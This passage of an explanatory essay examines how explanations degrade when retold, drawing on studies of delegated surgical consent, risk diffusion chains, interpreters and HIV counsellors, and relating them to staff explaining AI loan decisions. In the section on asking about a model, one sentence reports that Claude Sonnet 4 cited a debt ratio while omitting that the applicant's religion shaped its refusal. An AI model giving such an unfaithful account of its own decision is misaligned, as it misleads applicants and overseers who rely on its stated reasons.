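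Chen, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Informed Consent Objective Structured Clinical Exam (OSCE)*, had markers score 313 recordings of final-year medical students at one US school. Each student sought consent for a blood transfusion from an actor. Almost all explained what the procedure was, why the patient needed it and how it would help, and more than 95% mentioned risk. Far fewer gave a figure for the risk (35% in 2023 and 60% in 2024), and the rest mostly made a general statement about risks. The share who discussed alternatives rose from 82% to 91%.

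The students had little information about the case beforehand, so some may have had no numbers to give. The improvement may not be real, because a different year group took the exam in 2024 and that year's markers had no formal training in the scoring. The evidence for the omissions is stronger than the evidence for the improvement, since the markers were watching what students said. Simulated conversations like these are the most direct evidence here of what inexperienced delegates say, though the patients were actors and the students knew they would be assessed.

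### Senior doctors leave things out too

A small audit of paperwork offers tentative support for having surgeons seek consent themselves. Elsiddig and Hassan (2024), in *Practices of Informed Written Consent for Elective Urological Procedures*, checked 42 consent forms from one month at a Sudanese military hospital. Junior doctors had completed the essential parts of 10 of their 28 forms, registrars (more senior trainees) 8 of their 12, and consultants (the most senior grade) both of theirs. The gap between juniors and registrars is large, but in a sample this small it could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09).

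The meaning of "complete" is also unclear. The audit counted 20 forms as complete, but only 18 of the 42 recorded any risks and only 12 recorded alternatives, so at least two complete forms recorded no risks and at least eight recorded no alternatives. And a form is a poor record of a conversation, since a doctor can leave out risks that were explained or list risks that were not.

Sebastian, Wyld and Morgan (2023), in *Examining the variation in consent in general surgery*, gave 86 UK surgeons and trainees the same imaginary patient, a 38-year-old woman with suspected appendicitis, and asked what they would write on her consent form for keyhole removal of the appendix. They listed between 4 and 23 risks, with an average of 11.3. The senior doctors wrote less; for example, 3 of the 24 consultants listed a stoma (an opening in the abdomen that drains the bowel into a bag), compared with 13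 of the 16 most junior doctors.

The article states that trainees listed 3.6 times more risks than consultants. The overall average was 11.3, so consultants would have averaged fewer than four risks, which is impossible because everyone listed at least four. A difference of 3.6 risks fits the figures much better.

A longer list is not necessarily a better explanation. Some consultants thought the risk of a stoma was worth raising only when a scan or the patient's symptoms suggested it. A junior who cannot make that judgement may list everything to be safe, leaving the patient to work out which of 23 risks to worry about. But seniors also left out risks for reasons other than their judgement of the patient. In 12 interviews by Sebastian and colleagues, some surgeons left out complications because they had never seen one happen. One consultant acknowledged that patients who suffer a bile duct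 injury during gallbladder surgery die earlier, and said that surgeons do not tell them so. Only 12 of the 86 survey respondents would have discussed treating the appendicitis without surgery, for example with antibiotics, and there was no difference between grades.

Braddock and colleagues' *Surgery is certainly one good option* (2008) analysed 141 taped discussions between orthopaedic surgeons and older patients. HealthDay's *Education May Help Improve Surgeon-Patient Discussions* reports that the study found room for improvement in surgeons' own consultations too. Some of the problems with delegated consent would therefore occur without delegation. None of these studies randomly assigned patients to a junior or to the operating surgeon, so they can't show how much delegation itself adds to these problems.

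### What patients take away

Patients may understand little about their operation even when they have signed a properly completed consent form. Byrne, Napier and Cuschieri (1988), in *How informed is signed consent?*, interviewed 100 patients between two and five days after surgery. All knew that they had had an operation, but 27 did not know which organ the surgeon had operated on. This result does not show whether the explanation had been poor or the patients had forgotten it.

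*The Influence of Anesthesiologist Gender and Experience on Risk Understanding* (Puskarevic, Ehrentraut and colleagues, 2025) measured both what anaesthetists explained and what patients recalled. In Bonn, 94 anaesthetists saw 275 patients before surgery and recorded which of 15 risks they had explained. Those with less than a year's experience explained about two fewer risks than those with one to four years. But the number of risks patients could recall depended very little on which anaesthetist they had seen. Older patients recalled fewer. Two days after the consultation, patients who had used an interactive course on anaesthetic risks at home recalled about two more risks than the others.

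Patients recalled a median of 12 risks straight after the conversation, although the anaesthetists had recorded explaining a median of only 9. The patients had probably learned of some risks elsewhere or guessed correctly on the questionnaire. The anaesthetists were also explaining their own specialty rather than a surgeon's plan, so the results are more about inexperience than delegation. They still suggest caution about the other studies, because a junior's incomplete explanation may do less harm when patients have another source of information, and patients may not take in a complete one.

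### Asking a surgeon and asking about a model

When a junior doctor has to explain an unfamiliar operation, the surgeon can fill the gap in the junior's knowledge. The surgeon knows what the operation involves and what tends to go wrong, and has usually met the patient. If the patient asks why she can't have antibiotics, the junior can ask the surgeon, and ask again if the answer is unclear.

The loan consultant who read "unstable financial situation" about a customer with a good income and no debts had no way to ask a follow-up question from the page. Some banks have a risk analyst he could ask, and if the model is a short decision tree, the analyst can trace the refusal step by step. If it is a large neural network, the analyst can only use another method to produce another post-hoc explanation. A language model will answer follow-up questions fluently, which feels much more like asking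 the surgeon, but its answer may leave out what changed the decision, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4 cited the debt ratio and not the applicant's religion.

The comparison can make surgeons' reasoning seem clearer than it is. They too may give a tidy account of why they prefer one treatment, and two surgeons may give different accounts. The junior doctor's advantage is clearest for questions about what will happen in the operation and how often it goes wrong, because the answers are in textbooks and hospital records. A bank can find similar answers about its model by counting how often approved applicants fail to repay. But customers most often ask why the model turned them down, and that question has no counterpart in the junior doctor's conversation with a patient.

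The same distinction limits how far a bank can copy the Swansea leaflets. The leaflets worked because hernia repairs are much alike, so somebody could write the answers in advance. A bank can write a similar sheet on what data its system uses and whether staff can overrule it, but the sheet can't give the reasons for a particular refusal.

Hospitals also have a chance to catch a bad explanation before it does harm. *Should Obtaining Informed Consent Be Considered an Entrustable Professional Activity?* (2024) surveyed 85 senior surgeons in one US hospital system. Of the 81 who answered the question, 74 said they typically repeated the consent conversation when a trainee had already held one. Of all 85, 58 said they never handed over responsibility for it, which conflicts with what trainees report, so the surgeons' account may be too favorable. But even an occasional repeat is more than most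 refused borrowers get, because the "explainer-of-record" whom Lee and colleagues describe is usually the last person the customer talks to.

Staff who have someone to ask may still not ask. The Dublin doctors worked in a hospital full of people who knew the answers, but half of their responses about what they would do when unsure did not involve those people. The General Medical Council tells senior doctors to encourage questions and to make sure that colleagues know where to find support. A bank that made an analyst available to its consultants would need to do the same, particularly as some of them already worry about looking redundant.

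Junior doctors who look up an unfamiliar operation and then go ahead with the consent discussion will often explain it well enough, because a reliable page about appendix surgery is mostly true of a particular patient's appendix surgery. A loan officer who looks up why banks refuse loans will find common reasons, but the model may have used none of them.

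## What is lost and added when risk information is retold

A loan officer who can see the model's true reasons on the screen still has to explain them to the customer. Psychologists study how information changes when people retell it by using *diffusion chains*, in which one person tells a second what they have learned, the second tells a third, and so on. Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method in the early 1930s with a Native American story, which his British participants gradually altered to fit their own culture.

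### Ten people and an antibacterial agent

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, applied the method to information about a risk. They ran 15 chains, most with about ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six online articles that took different views of the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent used in everyday products. The researchers then shut down the computer and brought in a second person, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. Only one participant had heard of triclosan before, and that person could not answer basic questions about it.

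To measure content, the researchers listed 61 units of information, such as a link to cancer in mice, and traced each one through the transcripts from speaker to speaker, noting whether it had changed. To measure what they called the signal, two coders marked every sentence from the better-informed speaker as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan.

In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units of information. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. Later speakers added seven new units, two of which reached the end. Across all 15 chains, a unit's chance of disappearing was high at the first two positions and then settled at about 0.2 per step. Side effects were no more likely to survive than facts about where triclosan is found.

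The messages in different chains also became less alike. At the first position, an average of 53% of the units in one chain's message were missing from another's, rising to 87% by the tenth. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage.

Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their counts, about 24% of the negative statements remained by the tenth position, compared with 11% of the positive ones.

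### Why the sense of danger survived

Listeners adjusted their level of concern to the message they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a simple formula, in which concern runs from 0 to 1:

new concern = old concern + s × (negative share of the message − old concern)

The negative share excludes neutral sentences, and s is the strength of the influence, which they estimated at 0.45. A person with a concern of 0.3 who hears a message that is 80% negative would therefore move to 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.53. When that person passes the message on, they tend to keep the statements that fit their new opinion and drop the others. The concern can then persist even after all the facts that first caused it are lost. For example, someone who has forgotten the mice can still remember that triclosan sounded dangerous, and choose or supply other statements to match.

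The evidence is weaker for speakers than for listeners. People who were more worried shifted the message further towards harm, but the correlation was only 0.25. The researchers also measured worry after the conversations, so talking about dangers may have caused some of it.

Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, avoided this problem by asking people how concerned they were before they read anything. They recruited 146 people and analysed data from 141. Each person read the same six articles and wrote a message to inform someone else, so the study covered one retelling rather than a chain. People who were more concerned at the start wrote more negative messages (a correlation of 0.29), which supports the idea that speakers select what fits their existing opinion.

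Half of the participants had just given a speech and done mental arithmetic in front of stony-faced interviewers. The articles raised their concern by 11 points out of 100, compared with 23 for the others, and 37% of the sentences they wrote were negative, compared with 43%. Yet people who said they felt stressed when they arrived wrote more negative messages. Popovic and colleagues also suspect that stress caused by the risk itself would make people more alert to bad news. It is hard to tell from these results whether a tense meeting would make a loan consultant's explanation more or less negative.

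Their coding of the articles raises a doubt about the original chains. In the articles, 36% of sentences were negative and only 9% positive, so the chains began with alarming material. In the unstressed group's messages, the figures were 43% and 13%, a slightly less lopsided ratio. The neutral share fell from 55% to 44%, so at this one link people mainly replaced description with evaluation.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, had 14 chains of eight people pass on written messages about either nuclear energy or food additives. The chains started with articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Messages about nuclear energy became more negative along the chain, but those about food additives showed no significant trend. The growth in alarm therefore seems to depend on how frightening the topic is to begin with.

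Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated chains of like-minded people. When everyone starts out worried, even a neutral message soon matches their worry, and after 50 retellings most messages are strongly one-sided. A bank branch where all the staff distrust the lending software would be such a group, although an explanation for a customer rarely passes through more than two or three of them.

### A single retelling

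Even one intermediary can alter a message, as medical interpreting shows. For *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (2012), Flores, Abreu and colleagues analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 errors, or about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have had clinical consequences. That share was 22% with untrained interpreters, 20% with no interpreter and 12% with professional interpreters.

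Training made a large difference among the professionals. Those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2% of their errors could have had consequences. Those with less training made a median of 33, and 12% of their errors could have had consequences. Multiplying these figures gives, very roughly, one potentially harmful error every four visits for the better-trained group and four per visit for the other. Years of experience made no significant difference, just as Buffalo residents who had sought consent more often did not do it better. The researchers did not assign interpreters to training at random, so the better-trained ones may have differed in other ways, and only 20 of the visits had a professional interpreter.

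*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023) covers US recordings in which the most common error was *omission*, where the interpreter leaves out a word or phrase. Researchers also count *false fluency*, where someone confidently uses a wrong word or one that does not exist in the language. In one study in the review, healthcare staff were responsible for 76% of the false fluency in visits with a hospital interpreter. The interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone in 58% of those cases, and did not correct the mistake in the other 42%.

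Bank staff can make the same mistake within one language. Suppose a screen shows "high revolving utilisation", which means the applicant is using most of the credit available on their cards. A consultant who half understands the phrase might say, "You're spending too much." An applicant who owes £450 on a card with a £500 limit has high utilisation, but may spend very little.

Relatives who interpreted for emergency patients in Tehran added information more often than they left it out. Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, recorded 20 patients who spoke only Azeri and whose relatives interpreted into Persian for the doctor. The researchers had told the relatives not to add or omit anything. Two Azeri-speaking doctors who checked the recordings each counted 41 additions and 14 omissions. By their counts, just over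 a third of all the errors were clinically significant, though the article's discussion section gives the figure as about half.

All 15 relatives who lived with the patient added something when translating the patient's words, while the rate among the other five was 30%. Labaf and colleagues suggest that relatives filled the gap when they noticed they had forgotten a phrase, and that those who lived with the patient had more to add. This is tentative because the second group had only five relatives, but it fits the German loan consultants, who could offer many reasons because they had experience of other refusals.

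Retelling can also make a risk sound smaller. Daly, Montgomery and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating genetic test results within the family*, telephoned 561 close relatives of women tested for inherited mutations in two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer. The women had reported sharing their results, but 123 relatives said nobody had told them. Another 46 had forgotten the result, and 70 got it wrong. The other 322 (57%) could state it correctly about three months later.

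Among relatives who gave an account of the result, 91% were right when it was informative and 80% when it was not. Relatives were also less likely to remember being told of an uninformative result. The share who thought their own cancer risk was above average fell from 74% to 53% after they heard the news, even though most of the results were uninformative and did not rule out an inherited risk. Relatives described their views from before and after the news in the same telephone call, so some may have misremembered how worried they had been. Still, a woman who tells her sister "they didn't find anything" is close to the truth but leaves her more reassured than the test justifies.

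### How quickly facts disappear

Losses build up each time an explanation is retold. Suppose an explanation contains ten facts, and each fact has a 0.7 probability of surviving each retelling, independently of the others. The expected number left after n retellings is 10 × 0.7ⁿ, which is about five after two retellings and between three and four after three.

| Chance of keeping each fact | After one retelling | After two | After three |
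|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 |

The top row is close to the average rate in the written chains of Jagiello and Hills, who found that between 35% and 37% of statements were lost at each step. The bottom row matches the later steps of the triclosan chains. A bank could easily reach three retellings if a risk analyst briefs the front desk, the front desk tells the customer, and the customer tells a debt adviser. With a 0.7 chance of being repeated each time, an important fact, such as the customer's right to ask for a human review, has only a 34% chance of reaching the adviser.

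These figures are illustrative and were not measured at any bank. They are based on every fact being equally easy to lose, whereas real speakers favour facts that fit their opinion. They also leave out anything speakers add. The adviser may well hear ten reasons and be unable to tell which three or four came from the analyst.

### Four kinds of error

The errors in these studies are of four kinds: omission, substitution, addition and change of emphasis. The invented loan model can illustrate how each would change a list of AI reasons. Suppose the consultant's screen compares the applicant with the average applicant and lists his short time in his job (−0.8), more overdrafts than average (−0.6) and a slightly low income (−0.2).

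| Error | What the consultant says | What happens to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "It was your short time in the job." | He never hears about the overdrafts, though having two instead of six would have got him the loan. |
| Substitution | "It was your time in the job, some missed payments and your income." | He searches his credit file for missed payments that do not exist. |
| Addition | "It was all of those, and lenders are wary of your line of work." | He blames his occupation, which the formula does not use. |
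| Change of emphasis | "It was mostly your income, and a bit your job and the overdrafts." | He tries to earn more, although income counted least. |

The applicant has the best chance of catching the substitution because he knows whether he has missed a payment, but he may still defer to the consultant, as the German customer with no debts did. He has no way to notice an omission. Even a supervisor would struggle to catch a change of emphasis, because every reason the consultant gave is on the screen.

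Leaving something out is often harmless and sometimes necessary, as with the breast cancer model that used 500 inputs. Flores and colleagues judged that 82% of the errors they counted had no potential clinical consequences. But the applicant who hears only about his job doesn't learn the reason that would help him most next time.

### Staff with a written text

The triclosan participants differed from bank staff in ways that probably made them lose more information. They had to remember 18 minutes of reading about an unfamiliar subject, could not look anything up, and faced no consequences for mistakes. A consultant has a single page of bullet points and can keep it in view. According to a nursing handbook cited by the reference publisher EBSCO, staff at shift handovers retained 96 to 100% of the information when a printed sheet accompanied the spoken report, and 31 to 58% when they took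 notes on a spoken report. Structured procedures can also help. In the trial *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover*, one such procedure raised the amount of key information that emergency doctors remembered by 16%.

A written text may do more to keep the facts accurate than to keep the overall impression balanced. Jagiello and Hills split each of their chains at the sixth person, who distorted 20% of statements when given the original articles along with the previous message, and 61% when given only the message. But having the balanced articles did not make people's messages about nuclear energy any less negative, and they still passed on the slant of the person before them. If a colleague has already told a consultant that the system "hates the self-employed", rereading the page may correct the wording of the reasons without changing which of them the consultant stresses.

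Expertise also has mixed effects. In the written chains, people who knew more about the topic passed on messages that were less negative, though the effect was clear only for food additives. In Tehran, the relatives who knew the patient best added the most.

Staff also have motives that the volunteers lacked. A consultant may want to end an awkward meeting, keep a customer or avoid looking redundant, and any of these could lead them to make the message more reassuring instead of more alarming. The sheet of paper helps only if staff use it, and the German consultants often did not.

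## Why intermediaries sound more certain than the evidence allows

A consultant can relay every reason on the screen correctly and still mislead the customer about how certain those reasons are. This is hard to study in a bank because nobody can say exactly how sure the consultant ought to be. It is easier to study with medical tests, because researchers can calculate what a result means and compare that with what staff tell people.

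### What HIV counsellors told a low-risk client

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert (1998), in *AIDS Counselling for Low-Risk Clients*, studied how counsellors explain a positive HIV test to clients at low risk of infection. One of them visited 20 public health centres in 20 German cities as a client, because questionnaires reveal little about real sessions. He saw 14 physicians and six social workers, none of whom knew about the study. He was a 27-year-old heterosexual man in a monogamous relationship who did not use drugs, and he waited at least two weeks between rounds of visits so that bruises from the blood tests would not suggest drug use.

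He asked each counsellor how often the test misses an infection, how often it is positive for someone without the virus, how common HIV is among men like him, and how likely such a man is to be infected if he tests positive. When an answer was vague, he asked again, but no more than twice, because counsellors in the pilot visits had become angry when he pressed them further. For legal and ethical reasons he did not record the sessions, so the results come from notes he made during or just after each one.

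The answer to his last question is the *positive predictive value*, the share of people flagged by a test or model who really have the condition. It depends on three figures. *Prevalence* is how common the condition is in the group tested. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. From the published research, Gigerenzer and colleagues estimated a prevalence of 0.01% for men like the client, a sensitivity of 99.8%, and a specificity of 99.99% for the whole procedure, in which a laboratory repeats the first test and then confirms it with a different one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them:

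PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

PPV = (0.0001 × 0.998) / (0.0001 × 0.998 + 0.9999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.50

The top of the fraction is the share of all men tested who are infected and test positive. The bottom is that share plus the share who test positive without being infected. Infected and uninfected men who test positive are almost equal in number, so a man who tests positive has about a 50% chance of being infected.

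*Natural frequencies*, which are counts of people rather than percentages, give the same answer with much less effort. Of 10,000 men like the client, one has the virus and will almost certainly test positive. About one of the 9,999 others will test positive too, so only one of the two men who test positive is infected. In a group of 10,000 men where 1.5% have the virus, 150 infected men would test positive and there would still be only one false positive, so a positive result would be right 99.3% of the time.

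Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs were rough, and published estimates of the false positive rate varied widely. But every survey they found reported that false positives occur.

Thirteen of the 19 counsellors who answered the question about false positives said that none occur. Eleven of these said that repeated testing removed every error. Five said that false positives had happened in the 1980s but no longer did, and two said that they happened only in foreign countries such as France. One physician called a confirmed positive result "as solid as cast iron". When the client asked what a positive result would mean for him, 10 of the 18 who answered told him he would certainly have HIV, and another five put the chance at 99.9% or higher.

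Such answers can do serious harm. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a press report about a man from Dallas who became depressed and considered suicide after a positive routine test. About 18 months later a doctor made him take the test again, and it was negative.

### How the counsellors went wrong

An unwillingness to admit ignorance does not fully explain the counsellors' confidence. When the client asked how common HIV was among men like him, 16 of the 20 expressed uncertainty, pleaded ignorance or argued that nobody could determine the figure or use it. Yet most confidently said what a positive result meant, although that depends on the same figure. Some dismissed prevalence as irrelevant because, as one put it, "statistics don't help us in the individual case".

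Eight counsellors gave the client the same number for the sensitivity and the positive predictive value, confusing the chance that an infected man tests positive with the chance that a man who tests positive is infected. Five others wrongly assumed that repeated testing leaves no false positives and concluded, consistently with that assumption, that a positive result must be right. Eleven of the 18 began their answer with a phrase such as "As I have already said", apparently thinking that the client was repeating himself.

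One physician put the prevalence at about 0.1% and the sensitivity, specificity and predictive value all at 99.9%, which cannot all be true. Of 1,000 men, one would be infected and test positive, and one other would test positive by mistake, so the predictive value would be 50%. Several counsellors contradicted themselves like this without noticing, and some of them gave the client long, sophisticated lectures on proteins and testing methods. They knew their subject well but did not know what a result implied for the client.

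### Sixteen years later

Gigerenzer and colleagues sent their results to every counselling centre in Germany, with guidelines for explaining the test. Prinz, Feufel and colleagues then repeated the study with a 26-year-old client (*What Counselors Tell Low-Risk Clients About HIV Test Performance*, 2015). They drew two centres at random from each of the 16 German states. Two of the 32 counsellors would not answer the questions, one because she did not know the error rates.

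The test had improved in the meantime. With a specificity of 99.9996%, a positive result for a low-risk man is right about 96% of the time. Among 250,000 such men, 25 are infected and test positive, and one uninfected man tests positive by mistake. That specificity is the highest estimate Prinz and colleagues cite, and the lowest is 98.5%. At the 99.99% assumed in the first study, a positive result would still be right 50% of the time.

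Sixteen of the 30 counsellors denied that false positives occur, and 18 told the client that a positive result would make infection certain. (The count is 18 out of 30 in the article's table but 18 out of 29 in its text.) Only one gave an answer that the researchers could count as correct, even though their scoring was lenient in places. They accepted any specificity within two percentage points of the best estimate, including 99%, but at that specificity a low-risk man who tested positive would have a 1% chance of infection.

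The evidence is thin for Prinz and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of counselling had deteriorated. The share of counsellors who called a positive result certain was 10 of 18 in the first study and 18 of 30 in the second, and the second sample included many more social workers. "Certain" is also much less of an exaggeration at 96% than at 50%. It is clearer that sending out guidelines had not solved the problem, though after so long some counsellors may never have seen them.

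Some of this certainty came from the counsellors' sources. During the sessions, two of them consulted a reference book and concluded from it that the test never misses an infection after 12 weeks. Prinz and colleagues also cite a World Health Organization fact sheet according to which a confirmed positive result means that the person is infected. Staff who repeat such material word for word also overstate the certainty. A bank's page of reasons can lead staff to do the same if it doesn't show how close the decision was. Recipients are unlikely to object, since in one German survey 63% of adults believed that an HIV test result is absolutely certain.

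### What an AI alert means

A nurse who has to explain an AI alert needs to work out how likely the patient is to be ill. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients who may have a certain illness. Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 90%, and 5% of the patients have the illness. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill, and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 10% of the 950 who are not ill, which is 95. So 40 of the 135 flagged patients are ill, which means a flagged patient has about a 30% chance of having the illness.

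The supplier could truthfully advertise this model as about 90% accurate, because it classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly. If the nurse tells a flagged patient that the chance of illness is 90%, she triples the real figure. Her mistake resembles that of the eight counsellors who gave the client the test's sensitivity when he asked about his own risk.

The meaning of the alert also depends on where the hospital uses it. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in three groups.

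| Patients who have the illness | Ill and flagged | Not ill but flagged | Chance that a flagged patient is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

A nurse who moves from a specialist clinic to a general ward could therefore see the same alert and need to explain it very differently. The table uses the same model error rates for each group, and a hospital would have to check whether that is accurate.

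Repeating a test helps only if the second test can avoid the first one's mistake. One social worker in the 1998 study explained to the client that if the test confuses other antibodies with HIV antibodies, repeating it does not help. If the nurse runs the same model again on the same record, she will usually get the same answer, right or wrong. A blood test or a specialist's examination would add new evidence.

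Staff can also overstate a reassuring result. The model leaves 865 patients unflagged, and 10 of them, a little over 1%, are ill. A staff member who tells an unflagged patient "You're clear" presents a small risk as no risk, much as an Italian official did when he reassured the residents of L'Aquila shortly before the 2009 earthquake.

Natural frequencies make these mistakes easier to avoid. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 physicians in Munich did more than four times better at such problems when they saw counts of people instead of probabilities. None of the 20 counsellors in the first study explained the test this way, and only three of the 30 in the second did. But a better format does not help someone who already believes the errors do not exist. Two of those three counsellors used their counts to argue that the confirmatory test catches every false positive.

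### Why people feel that they understand

The arithmetic shows that the counsellors were wrong, but not why they felt so sure. Part of the reason may be that people generally overestimate how well they understand things, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

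People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have found the illusion in experts too. It may help explain why the junior doctors felt confident about consent while leaving out much of what a patient needs to hear.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. A loan consultant who has used the lending software every day for years knows which data to enter, which button to click and which kinds of customers tend to be refused. This real knowledge can easily feel like knowledge of how the model decides.

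A bank might try to use the finding by asking consultants to write out, step by step, how the model reaches a refusal. They would probably discover that they could not, but they might not then talk to customers more cautiously. A well-known 2013 study by Fernbach and colleagues reported that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain how policies work. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated its experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed replication from 2023. These failures concern political opinions rather than zippers, so they do not count against the original illusion, but they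 make it less safe to assume that people who notice a gap in their knowledge will act differently.

People may also feel that they understand something because they believe that somebody else does. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, tested this with invented natural phenomena, which they described only briefly and did not explain. According to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), 69 people in the first experiment read about phenomena such as a new kind of glowing rock. Those told that scientists understood the phenomena rated their own understanding at 2.42 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.79 for those told that scientists did not.

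A second experiment, with 106 people, added a case in which scientists understood the phenomenon but had to keep their knowledge secret. The average rating was 1.93 when the scientists could share their knowledge, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when they had none. So the scientists' knowledge raised ratings mainly when people could in principle get access to it. Two further experiments, with about 500 people in total, ruled out several other explanations, such as social pressure to claim understanding. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, reports the same pattern in China.

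These experiments had no neutral condition, in which people learned nothing about what scientists knew. *The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* added a neutral condition in three experiments with 1,080 people. Compared with participants who were told nothing about experts, those told that experts did not understand the subject rated their own understanding lower, while being told that experts did understand it made no difference. On this evidence, people lose some of their feeling of understanding when they learn that experts lack it, rather than gaining it from experts who understand.

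If this carries over to AI, hearing that the developers understand the model would not make a loan consultant more confident, because the consultant would already assume it. Telling staff plainly that nobody can fully trace how a large model reached its answer might lower their confidence to a more suitable level. The effect would probably be small, since the differences in the original experiments were well under one point on a 7-point scale and most participants did not feel they understood the phenomena. It therefore cannot by itself explain why a counsellor would use a phrase like "cast iron".

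Staff also can't count on noticing when an explanation has failed. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Chinese speakers overestimated how well Americans understood their Mandarin, even when they knew the Americans spoke no Chinese. The Americans also overestimated how much they had understood. A consultant and a customer who share a language have more reason to believe they have understood each other, so they have less reason to check.

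### Do AI explanations make professionals too confident?

An on-screen explanation might make people feel that they understand a model better without improving their judgement. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations of a model felt that they understood it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to charts about an AI decision increased people's sense of understanding and their trust. The rise in trust came mostly through the sense of understanding, so if that sense were mistaken, much of the added trust could be misplaced.

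Researchers can only tell whether explanations cause overconfidence if they separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues did this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked ten UK clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Each clinician judged 65 images alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the model's training.

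| Stage | Average error | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.5 days | 3.18 |
| Model's estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 |
| Estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 3.39 |

The explanation produced a statistically significant rise in confidence but not in accuracy. This is weaker evidence of false confidence than it sounds, because the rise was only 0.06 points on a 5-point scale and the average error did fall. Nicolson and colleagues also compared each person's confidence ratings across stages, but tested the errors as though different people had taken part in each stage, which makes a real improvement in accuracy harder to detect. The effect also varied widely between clinicians. Some did worse with explanations, and neither their experience nor their earlier opinions of AI predicted which ones.

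*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their confidence rose significantly when they used the system, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. The study compared the whole system with no AI, so the explanations may not have been responsible.

Confidence and accuracy diverged more clearly in an experiment on non-professionals. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people puzzles in which they worked out the missing panel of a visual pattern. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

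Cohen and colleagues found a different result with logic questions from the US law school admission test. Among 80 people, those who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time, better than the AI's own 60%. People with explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. A likely reason is that a reader can check a written argument against the question line by line, which a loan consultant cannot do with an explanation like "unstable financial situation".

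Explanations have also improved professionals' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. Thirty-four of them improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, found that explainable AI raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and their diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, nearly the same proportion. Some of the gains in performance may have come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations, but the review does not support the idea that explanations usually raise confidence without improving performance.

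Explanations sometimes do not affect confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none and found average confidence between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations changed neither participants' confidence nor how often they accepted the AI's advice. Eye-tracking showed that participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The explanation seems to have reassured them instead of helping them check the plan.

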